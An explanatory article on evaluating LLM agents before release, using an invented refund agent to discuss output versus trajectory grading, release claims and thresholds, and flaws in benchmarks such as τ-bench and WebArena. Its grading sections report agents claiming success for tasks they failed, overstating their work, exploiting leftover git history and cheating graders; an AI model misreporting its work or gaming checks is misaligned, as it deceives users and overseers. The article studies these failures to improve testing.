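# Evaluating an LLM agent before release: output grading, trajectory grading and how much evidence is enough

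## What is tested when an LLM agent is evaluated

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. For example, a chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, while an agent can also open the customer's account, find the order and pay the money back. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The notice covers only agents whose actions cause persistent changes outside the system. Those changes make an agent riskier to release and harder to test.

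To evaluate an agent, a team gives it a task, lets it work, and applies a rule to decide whether it succeeded. Teams do this for several purposes. The release decision has the most at stake, because it determines whether the agent may act for real customers, with real money or data.

An evaluation of an LLM agent always tests the model and its software together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as a unit. If a developer swaps the model, rewrites its instructions or changes a tool, the old test results no longer describe the current agent.

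### A refund agent and its test

In an invented example, an online shop wants a refund agent to handle 10,000 requests a month. The agent has seven tools: it can find a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy, check whether an order is eligible, issue a refund, escalate to a human colleague, and reply to the customer. One of the shop's rules is that the agent must check eligibility before issuing any refund.

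Before release, the shop's team wrote 200 cases. A case is one test problem with a defined starting situation and a rule for success. In one case, a customer received a cracked kettle nine days ago and wants the money back, and the correct outcome is a single full refund to the card used for the purchase. The agent works on each case inside an environment. Here, the environment is a copy of the shop's systems filled with fictitious customers and orders, so every tool works but no real money moves. A run is one attempt by the agent at one case. The team ran each case five times, for a total of 1,000 runs.

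Each run leaves three kinds of evidence. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the model wrote down. The final reply is the last message the agent sends to the user. The end state is what is true in the environment after the run, such as which refunds are in the database. The final reply may not match the end state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

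A grader is whatever gives the verdict on a run. It may be code, a person, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. In output grading, the grader judges a run by its final reply, its end state or tests on what it produced, and ignores the steps. In trajectory grading, the grader judges the steps, either alone or along with the output, using methods that range from fixed rules to LLM judges that read the whole record.

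*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never receives. When the conversation ends, code checks that the database matches the one correct version, written in advance, and that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. A run passes only if both checks succeed. This is fair only if each request has exactly one right ending under the policy. The researchers refined the tasks by trial and error, running every shop task more than 40 times and checking the ones the agent rarely or never solved for ambiguous instructions.

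The refund agent's 1,000 runs came out as follows.

| Result of the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Right end state, eligibility check done | 890 |
| Right end state, correct refund paid without the eligibility check | 50 |
| Wrong end state | 60 |

The end state was right in 940 runs, and 890 runs were clean. No refund went to the wrong person. That mistake would be easiest to make in the 12 of the 200 cases where the person writing asks about another customer's order. When customers ask about their own orders, the agent has little chance to refund a stranger. Whether these counts are good enough depends on the thresholds the shop sets for release.

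### One run with a skipped check

The kettle case shows how a run can land in the middle row of the table. The steps of that run were these:

1. The customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.
2. The agent searches for the customer by email address and gets one matching record.
3. It looks up the order: one kettle, $42, delivered nine days ago, paid by card.
4. It reads the policy, under which damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days of delivery, after an eligibility check.
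5. It issues a refund of $42 to the card, and the refund tool returns a success message.
6. It tells the customer that $42 is on its way.

The eligibility check belongs between steps 4 and 5. That tool looks up information that is not on the order page, such as whether the warehouse has already sent a replacement. In this case the warehouse had not sent one, so the refund was correct.

| Evidence | What a grader finds there | Verdict |
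|---|---|---|
| Final reply | A polite message with the right amount | Pass |
| End state | One refund, $42, to the right card | Pass |
| Trajectory | Customer search, order lookup, policy, refund; no eligibility check | Fault |

A silent fault is a wrong step that leaves the end state correct. The agent skipped the check in 50 runs, and the end state was correct each time. The mistake would appear in the database only if the agent skipped the check for a customer who already has a replacement kettle, because that customer would then receive a refund as well.

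A hurried reader can misread even the trajectory. Suppose that after step 4 the agent wrote in its reasoning that nine days is within the limit, so the order is eligible. The reader could mistake that sentence for the tool call the agent should have made at that point.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own benchmark, τ-bench. They wrote that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run, since an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database correct. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to τ-bench and had an LLM judge read the full records, looking for violations that included missing identity checks and wrong charges or refunds. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. An end-state check would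 normally catch those too, but it cannot detect a missing identity check.

Evaluators also read trajectories to check the evaluation itself. For example, a pass that an agent got by cheating looks like any other pass until someone reads the trajectory. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes work on tools that search transcripts for measurement errors and for cases where a model cheated.

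### Why agents are harder to test

Testing a model that answers one question is fairly simple. The model gets one input and produces one output, and a grader compares that output with what it should be. Testing an agent doesn't fit this pattern, for several reasons.

An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake affects later steps. If a task needs seven steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and errors can't be repaired, all seven will succeed in about 93% of runs (0.99 to the seventh power). This is only a rough guide, because real agents notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows how an agent with no obvious weakness at any single step can still fail several times in a hundred.

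The agent's steps also change the environment. If one run refunds the kettle and the database isn't reset, the next run starts with the kettle already refunded, and an agent that correctly declines to refund it again will fail the case. Leftover changes can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history, the log of code changes, from previous runs. Each run therefore needs a fresh copy of the starting environment.

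An agent can reach the same result by several valid routes. The refund agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the order, and a test should accept both. For this reason, τ-bench and its successors check the final database and reply instead of matching the path (*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, 2026). Anthropic has found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of. Even a fixed end state can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking case by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better, though an airline might well have marked it down. But some steps are compulsory, such as the shop's eligibility check, so a release test has to distinguish the usual sequence of steps from the sequence that the rules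 require.

Finally, the same agent can succeed at a case in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this over 60,000 runs. The study ran three models in two kinds of agent software on 500 programming tasks, ten times each at two settings of the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was scored. Setting the temperature to 0, which should in principle remove chance, did not help, because the computing systems that serve the models introduce small variations of their own. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended up using different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but solved only 15.5% in every one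 of five attempts.

Those were open-weight models well short of the frontier, and the evidence on whether frontier models still have this problem is mixed. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 62.1% of a set of game-programming tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 34.5% in all three. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the same model attempted 50 ordinary computer-use tasks five times each. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six, which is close to perfect repeatability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case from business software, in which one model's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs that started from identical environments, though this task was picked as an illustration. Repeatability seems to depend heavily on the task, so a team can't rely on a figure from somebody else's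 benchmark.

An average success rate hides whether an agent fails on the same cases every time. The refund agent's 60 wrong end states could come from 12 cases that it gets wrong in all five runs, or from 60 cases that it gets wrong in one run out of five. Either way, 940 end states are correct. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure the probability that k runs of the same case all succeed. In the first situation, 94% of the cases pass all five runs; in the second, 70% do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group as Rabanser and colleagues, explains that a team can identify a fixed set of failing cases and address them, perhaps by sending such requests to a person, but can't do this when the failing cases change from run to run.

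How much inconsistency a user can tolerate also depends on whether someone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reviews, with an unattended customer-service agent, whose output takes effect directly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in unattended customer service. The refund agent pays out without review. If live requests resembled the 200 cases, it would produce about 600 wrong end states a month at the tested rates, and about 500 correct refunds that nobody had checked.

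### Testing to improve and testing to decide a release

The same cases, environment and graders can serve two different purposes, and teams run into problems when they substitute one for the other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of government evaluators, advises testers to decide first why they are running an evaluation, because the purpose affects every later choice, from which tests to select to how to report scores.

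*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of software testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures where they seem likely so that developers can fix them. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and sees which failures occur. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues found no simple answer to which method leaves a program more reliable, but they concluded that debug testing gives no technically defensible estimate of the resulting reliability. Testers looking for failures pick odd and difficult inputs, so the failure rate on those inputs is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use.

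Their analysis assumed programs that always give the same result for the same input. Agents do not, so testing them requires repeated runs, but the distinction still holds. The analysis also weighted failures only by how often they would occur, whereas a release test has to consider their consequences too. Requests about someone else's order may be rare in the shop's mail, but one wrong payment of that kind could do more harm than many late ones, so the shop has good reason to include such cases on purpose.

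Improvement testing for agents is much like debug testing. Anthropic advises teams to begin early with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough when each change to the agent has a large effect. It also describes suites that start with a low pass rate, to give developers a target, and others that should stay near 100%, to warn them when a change breaks something that used to work. These tests help developers improve the agent. However, a perfect score on 40 past failures shows that the agent now handles those 40, while its failure rate on next month's requests remains unknown.

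Another problem is that developers keep changing the agent until it passes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested this with an automatic method that repeatedly rewrites the software around a model to raise its score. The researchers ran the method on 45 command-line tasks, used 10 more to pick the best version, and tested that version on 34 new tasks. Success rates on the new tasks changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, which was not a significant gain, although the method did improve scores on the tasks it had trained on. Thirty-four tasks are too few to rule out a small real benefit, but a large one should have shown up.

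Such gains can be real. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version of the method, which rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or reacts to words found only in certain tasks. With the model held fixed, the success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and the improvement carried over to tasks not used for tuning. A team can't tell from its score on the tuning tasks whether its own gains are real. It needs held-out cases, which are kept aside while the developers choose the agent and its settings.

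The refund agent's 1,000 runs can support a release decision only if the developers did not tune the agent on those 200 cases. If they reworked its instructions each time a case failed, the 940 figure measures how well they fixed problems they had already seen. The shop would need new cases to learn how the agent handles requests the developers haven't seen. Once the team has used failures on the new cases to fix the agent, those cases also become improvement tests.

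## Stating what the release claims and what bar it must meet

The refund agent left the right end state in 940 of its 1,000 runs, and in 890 of those it had also made the eligibility check. If the shop chose its standard after seeing these counts, a manager who wants to launch could propose requiring the right end state in 90% of runs, which the agent would pass, while a more cautious colleague could propose requiring both the right end state and the eligibility check in 90% of runs, which it would fail. Both standards are reasonable, so whoever chose the standard at that point would also be deciding whether to release the agent.

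More measures make this worse. If an agent isn't good enough, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of making it look good enough by luck, at least one will do so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Measures of the same runs are usually correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A team avoids this by writing its release claim before the runs begin. The release claim is a statement about how the agent behaves in a defined use, and the evidence must support it before release. Writing it early also helps the team choose test cases, such as the requests about another customer's order. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that testing without a claim is unfocused and can satisfy a required process without helping anyone decide.

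### What the claim has to name

Reliability engineers have long made claims of this kind about machines. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply three of their requirements to AI: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They count unacceptable processes as failures alongside wrong results, so a correct refund paid without the eligibility check is a failure. They also count it as a success when a system notices that it can't reach a sound conclusion and hands the case to a person. Under that rule alone, an agent that escalated every request would score 100%, so the shop counts escalation as correct only where the policy calls for it.

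The shop's full claim looks like this:

| Part of the claim | What the shop wrote |
|---|---|
| Use | Refund requests, about 10,000 a month |
| Users | Anyone who writes in about a refund, including people asking about someone else's order |
| Agent | One named version of the model, with its exact instructions and seven tools |
| Permissions | Read customer and order records, issue refunds, escalate, reply |
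| Human review | None before a refund goes out; staff handle what the agent escalates |
| Success rule | The end state is correct, and the agent checked eligibility before any refund |
| Bars | At least 87% of requests succeed; at most 0.1% end in a refund to the wrong person |
| Confidence | 95% for each bar |

The line about human review shows that this agent works unattended. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to recommend that evaluators say whether the agent will assist a person or work alone.

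The line about the agent's version is hard to keep to. Many companies rent their model from a supplier, which may update it without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The shop therefore needs a version that the supplier has promised not to change, or a way to detect changes.

The confidence line is needed because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of how the agent will behave. For the 87% bar, the team calculates the lowest true success rate that fits the results, using a method that errs at most 5% of the time. That rate must be at least 87%. For refunds to the wrong person, the team calculates the highest rate that fits, which must be at most 0.1%. So an observed success rate of 89% doesn't guarantee a pass, and neither does a test with no refunds to the wrong person.

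### Why one weighted score is not enough

A team with several measures needs a rule for combining them into one decision. A weighted score multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the shop is choosing between the agent it tested and a faster version:

| Measure | Weight | Tested agent | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs correct and by procedure | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
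| Share of runs with no refund to the wrong person | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Speed, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Weighted score | | 0.894 | 0.930 |

The faster version scores higher even though it sends refunds to the wrong person in 2% of requests, or about 200 times a month. Those refunds lower its score by only 0.006, while its extra speed alone raises it by 0.03. Giving severe failures more weight doesn't solve the problem, because they are so rare that the share of runs without one stays close to 1. Even with a weight of 0.9, 200 misdirected refunds a month would lower the score by only 0.018.

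Two published readiness scores add a gate to try to deal with this. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines up to six measures, including policy compliance, cost and speed. The weights depend on the team's priorities, but even the "risk-first" set gives policy compliance a weight of only 0.25. If compliance falls from 100% to 80%, the score drops by 0.05, which a rise of 0.33 in the speed measure would offset. The harness therefore also blocks any version that breaks policy, whatever its score.

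To test the gate, Maiorano removed key safety constraints from a system that routes support tickets. The share of replies that complied with policy fell by 93 percentage points on one set of tickets and 97 on another, and the gate blocked the release. Almost any check would detect a drop that large, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would catch a small one. The score also leaves out any measure that a test didn't collect and spreads that measure's weight over the rest. Policy compliance didn't apply in 162 experiments on answering questions from documents, so a high score there carried no information about it. Maiorano lists the missing measures next to the score, but a reader who sees only the score could easily be misled.

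*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents the ProofAgent Index, a score built specifically for agents. The index is the geometric mean of four scores out of 100, which cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, evidence of compliance, and governance, such as who monitors it. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores (and here takes the fourth root), one low score lowers the index more than it would lower an ordinary average. Some findings, such as a critical safety failure, also cap the index at 64, one point below the minimum for a release with caveats.

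The geometric mean gives limited protection against a single low score. One healthcare agent in the study scored 52 for behaviour and 92, 92 and 93 on the other three measures. Its index was 80, compared with 82 for an ordinary average. No cap applied, so the agent fell in the "ready with caveats" band. It then failed its final test.

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, combining two industries, three models and two levels of context. Each configuration got an index from 25 turns of adversarial conversation, then a pass or fail from 10 different turns. Four passed and eight failed. Across the 32 pairs of one passing and one failing configuration, the index ranked the passing one higher in 31 and tied in the other, for a ranking score (AUC) of 0.98 out of 1. Bousetouane reports 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, but the study's own results don't support that figure. Every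 passing configuration scored at least 96 for behaviour and every failing one about 52 or less, so behaviour alone separated the twelve perfectly and the other three scores added nothing to the prediction. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and the company's software both set the traps and judged the answers. Neither author compared a score with failures in live use.

### Requiring every check, and setting hard limits

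A team can instead require every check to pass. The shop does this within each run, so a polite reply and a correct refund can't make up for a skipped eligibility check. However, each added check introduces its own errors. If ten checks each independently fail 1% of faultless runs, about 10% of faultless runs will fail at least one. The rule also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a payment to a stranger. It works best with a short list of checks that cover only compulsory behavior.

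The shop requires the release to meet both an average and a hard limit. The 87% bar is an average over all kinds of requests, so strong results on damaged goods can make up for weak results on late deliveries. The 0.1% limit on refunds to the wrong person applies separately, and no other result can make up for exceeding it, so the faster version fails regardless of its speed.

It is tempting to fold severity into the average instead, using a standard formula from risk analysis:

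risk = probability of a violation × expected severity, given a violation

Rabanser and colleagues use this formula with severities of 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1.0 for a high one, and score each run by its worst violation. If the shop rates a skipped eligibility check as low, the agent's 50 skipped checks in 1,000 runs give a risk of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. If the shop rates paying the wrong person as high, an agent that never skips the check but pays the wrong person in 1.25% of requests has the same risk, 0.0125 × 1.0 = 0.0125. That agent would pay the wrong person about 125 times a month.

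The formula helps compare agents with similar kinds of faults, but it can score many small faults the same as a few severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% looks fine on average, so they treat safety as a hard constraint and accept no decline in it.

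A hard limit can also rule out an agent that a purely economic comparison might favour releasing. An agent that pays the wrong person in 0.11% of requests fails, even if it is better than the alternative at everything else. The shop still has a good reason not to trade wrong payments against quicker refunds, because the customers who would lose money are not the ones who would get their refunds sooner.

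### Where the numbers come from

Public guidance describes how to evaluate a system but leaves each organisation to set its own objectives. NIST issued two drafts in 2026 that cover agents. The January draft, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also covers language models and starts with defining objectives. The August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. The best-practice document from the international network of government evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), puts agent evaluations out of scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents, which include a structured risk assessment before deployment, according to National Law Review's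 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety arguments for AI and found that many relied on the system being "no worse than" some baseline without giving a threshold, or without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

One way to set the bar is to work from costs. Suppose the agent saves the shop $3 per request compared with its staff, and an ordinary fault costs $30 to fix. The agent's fault rate can then be up to 10 percentage points higher than the staff's before the saving is gone ($3 ÷ $30). If a refund to the wrong person costs $1,000 on average, counting the lost money, the investigation and the compensation, the margin for that mistake alone is 0.3 percentage points. The same calculation explains why bars differ so much between industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion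 flight hours, which makes sense where an error can kill hundreds of people.

Autonomy and reversibility change the bar because they change how much harm a failure does. If a colleague approved every refund, most wrong ones would take only a minute of the colleague's time, provided the colleague noticed them. If the shop held payments for a day, it could cancel any mistake it found in that time. Permissions can also prevent some failures. A refund tool that rejects any amount above the order price makes large overpayments impossible, and the shop can then test that code instead of estimating how often the agent overpays.

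The bar also depends on the alternative to the agent, which for the shop is its staff. A supervisor applied the same success rule to a sample of requests that staff had handled and found that 87% passed. The shop made that its bar for the agent, although the cost calculation would have allowed a lower one, because mistakes also waste customers' time and cause them trouble. The 87% is an estimate from a sample, and the comparison is fair only if the staff and the agent face a similar mix of requests.

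Comparing a new agent with the version it replaces takes less testing, since the team can run both on the same cases. But if the team accepts any new version that is no more than 2 points worse than the last, five releases can lower the success rate by 10 points without any of them failing the comparison. A fixed minimum success rate, such as the shop's 87%, prevents this.

The shop set its limit for refunds to the wrong person at 0.1% of requests, a third of the break-even figure. At 10,000 requests a month, that allows up to ten such refunds, which would cost about $10,000, compared with savings of $30,000. The 87% bar allows up to 1,300 failed requests a month, about as many as the staff fail now.

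### The argument between the tests and the claim

Even with a clear claim and good results, someone has to explain why the results support the claim. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and car industries have done this for decades with a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by rigorous evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it.

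The refund agent is tested on fictitious customers in a copy of the shop's systems, but the release claim is about real customers. The shop therefore has to show that the test cases resemble live requests, that the copy behaves like the real systems, that the graders are right, and that it will release the same version it tested. If any of these is false, 1,000 good runs may prove very little.

Richard and colleagues think this argument is the weak point for agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence stays valid. They conclude that agents weaken all eight. They think the record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions, remain possible as methods mature. Where evidence can't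 be obtained, they recommend giving the claim an expiry date and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. Military command is a much harder setting than a shop because enemies try to deceive the system and several agents work together. Still, the shop will find it easier to defend "handles refund requests under this policy with these tools" than "is a safe customer-service agent".

A claim also doesn't transfer easily from one organisation to another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of four spent 12 weeks on a safety case for an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The team hoped to reuse a published case from Google DeepMind, which claimed that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly working against its operators).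 That case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The researchers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

The team narrowed the planned use and designed extra controls, but had no evidence that the controls worked. So it changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and the tests that a later deployment would need.

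## Grading the output: final replies, end states and software tests

The shop's argument for release depends on its graders being right, including the output grader that produced the count of 940 correct end states. A false pass counts a failed run as a success, which could put a bad agent in front of customers. A false fail counts a good run as a failure, which could block the release of a good agent or lead developers to fix something that already works.

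A benchmark is a published set of test cases with graders attached. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a sound benchmark meets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success exactly when the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. The paper builds the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around these conditions and applies it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven fell short on outcome validity and seven on task validity.

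### Judging the final reply

The simplest output grader compares the agent's reply with an expected answer. Code can require the whole reply to match, or only check that it contains a piece of text, such as "$42" in the kettle case. For open-ended replies, a team can give an LLM judge a list of criteria or ask a person. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between these three methods. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects valid answers that its author didn't foresee. An LLM judge handles varied wording, but it costs more, can grade the same reply differently each time, and needs checking against human judgement. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

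Text matching can reject correct replies and accept wrong ones. A search for "$42" rejects "We have refunded forty-two dollars" but accepts "We can't refund the $42", as well as any reply that lists every possible amount. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, which tests agents on websites, ignores the rest of the reply when it searches for the expected text. Its LLM judge also accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A". They estimate that these flaws raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

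False fails can distort a score far more. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers using their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. Anthropic then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results depended on chance, so no agent could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive agent software, the score was 95%. It's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from fixing the grader, since the tasks and agent software also changed. But the model was the same throughout, so the original score badly understated its ability.

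A team can avoid the rounding problem by stating the required format in the task and accepting answers within a set tolerance. False replies that are clear and well formatted are harder to deal with.

### Replies that report work the agent didn't do

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what agents tell customers after failing a task. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 1,730 ended in the wrong state. Advani called a failure a "false success" if the agent claimed in its last message to have completed the action. For example, an airline agent might confirm a changed reservation and a $686 refund when the database contains neither.

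In the airline and shop tasks, 45% to 48% of failures were false successes, or about one in ten of all runs. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking produced long reasoning before it replied, but the reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked, not checks of whether it had.

In a third set of tasks, about phone service, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer could check the result independently in these tasks, which Advani suggests may have kept the agents' claims accurate. But this was the only set with such a check, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

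Advani sorted the messages by searching for telltale phrases, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. A second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting messages, because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent filled in that field, it recorded success in 75.8%. Those runs came from older models, and Advani left out two kinds of agent software that always record success, so the figure doesn't describe agents in general.

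Coding agents also overstate their results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it analysed (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of agent failures, 10.3% of the reports described an agent that misrepresented its own actions. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so 10.3% is not a rate per run.

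A team can test for this by making some tasks impossible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues, who broke tools and removed files the agents needed. Agents concealed the problem and reported success. The shop could make its refund tool return an error in some cases and pass only the runs in which the agent either tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through or escalates the case.

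Advani gave LLM judges the whole record, but they did little better than guessing. A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns did better. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier could help with live requests, where nobody has specified the correct end state in advance. In a release test, the team knows the correct end state and can check the database instead.

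### Comparing the end state with the expected one

An end-state grader compares the final state of the agent's environment with a version the team prepared. τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline, does this with its database and also searches the agent's messages for required facts.

In one example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but asks to hear both amounts. To pass, the agent must leave the database with only one change, the bottle's return with a refund to the customer's credit card, and its messages must include "54.04" and "41.64".

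Comparing the agent's end state with the correct one costs almost nothing. With GPT-4o as the agent in 2024, running a shop task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. Most of the effort goes into writing tasks with exactly one correct ending and building an environment the team can reset.

The comparison should also cover records that the agent ought to leave alone. A grader that checks only for the $42 refund would pass a run that refunded the kettle and then refunded a second order by mistake. The grader should check for the effect itself rather than a sign of it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites, and one of its attacks works by making the database pause. The benchmark's grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even where the database never ran it. Zhu and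 colleagues found that this flaw raised scores by 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, which beats the 35% that a GPT-4o agent scored. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. The database comparison is right to pass the agent on these tasks, but passing them doesn't show that the agent can read ticket rules. In a further 2% of the airline tasks, an agent could pass by pasting the entire database into its reply.

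A related test is to remove the policy from the agent's instructions and see how much its score falls. When Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks the agent passed, so those tasks were a weak test of whether it follows rules. The refund shop could run its own 200 cases without the policy. If the score barely changed, the cases would show little about how the agent handles the policy.

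τ-bench's airline tasks also failed good runs, in some cases because the answer key was wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand in *SABER*, a study from Amazon. One answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks, the simulated customer's instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, one told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the grader accepted only one.

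Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and filled in the instructions, then compared scores on the airline tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. The original scores differed by only a few points on 50 tasks, so that ranking may have been partly luck, and fuller instructions may also have made some tasks easier. Still, a company that chose its model from the original scores could have picked the wrong one.

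Rabanser and colleagues, who relied on this audit, counted errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and used only the other 26. Their count is lower than 31 presumably because some vague instructions still lead to a single end state. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page now carries a warning about the same 24 tasks, citing incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped these tasks, accuracy rose significantly. So did the agents' apparent ability to judge their own work, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

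These errors may also affect Advani's results. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench had carried over the flawed airline and shop tasks. If the runs that Advani studied included any of these tasks, some "false successes" were correct runs marked as failures because the answer key was wrong.

An answer key can also go out of date. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, sent them to live websites. When Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low. The refund shop avoids this by testing in a copy of its own systems, but it has to update the answer keys whenever the refund policy changes.

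### Running tests on code

Agents that write software are usually graded with software tests, because a computer can run what they produce. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human programmer dealt with it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent never sees these tests, and a run succeeds only if all of them pass.

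Finding good problems takes much more work than running the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

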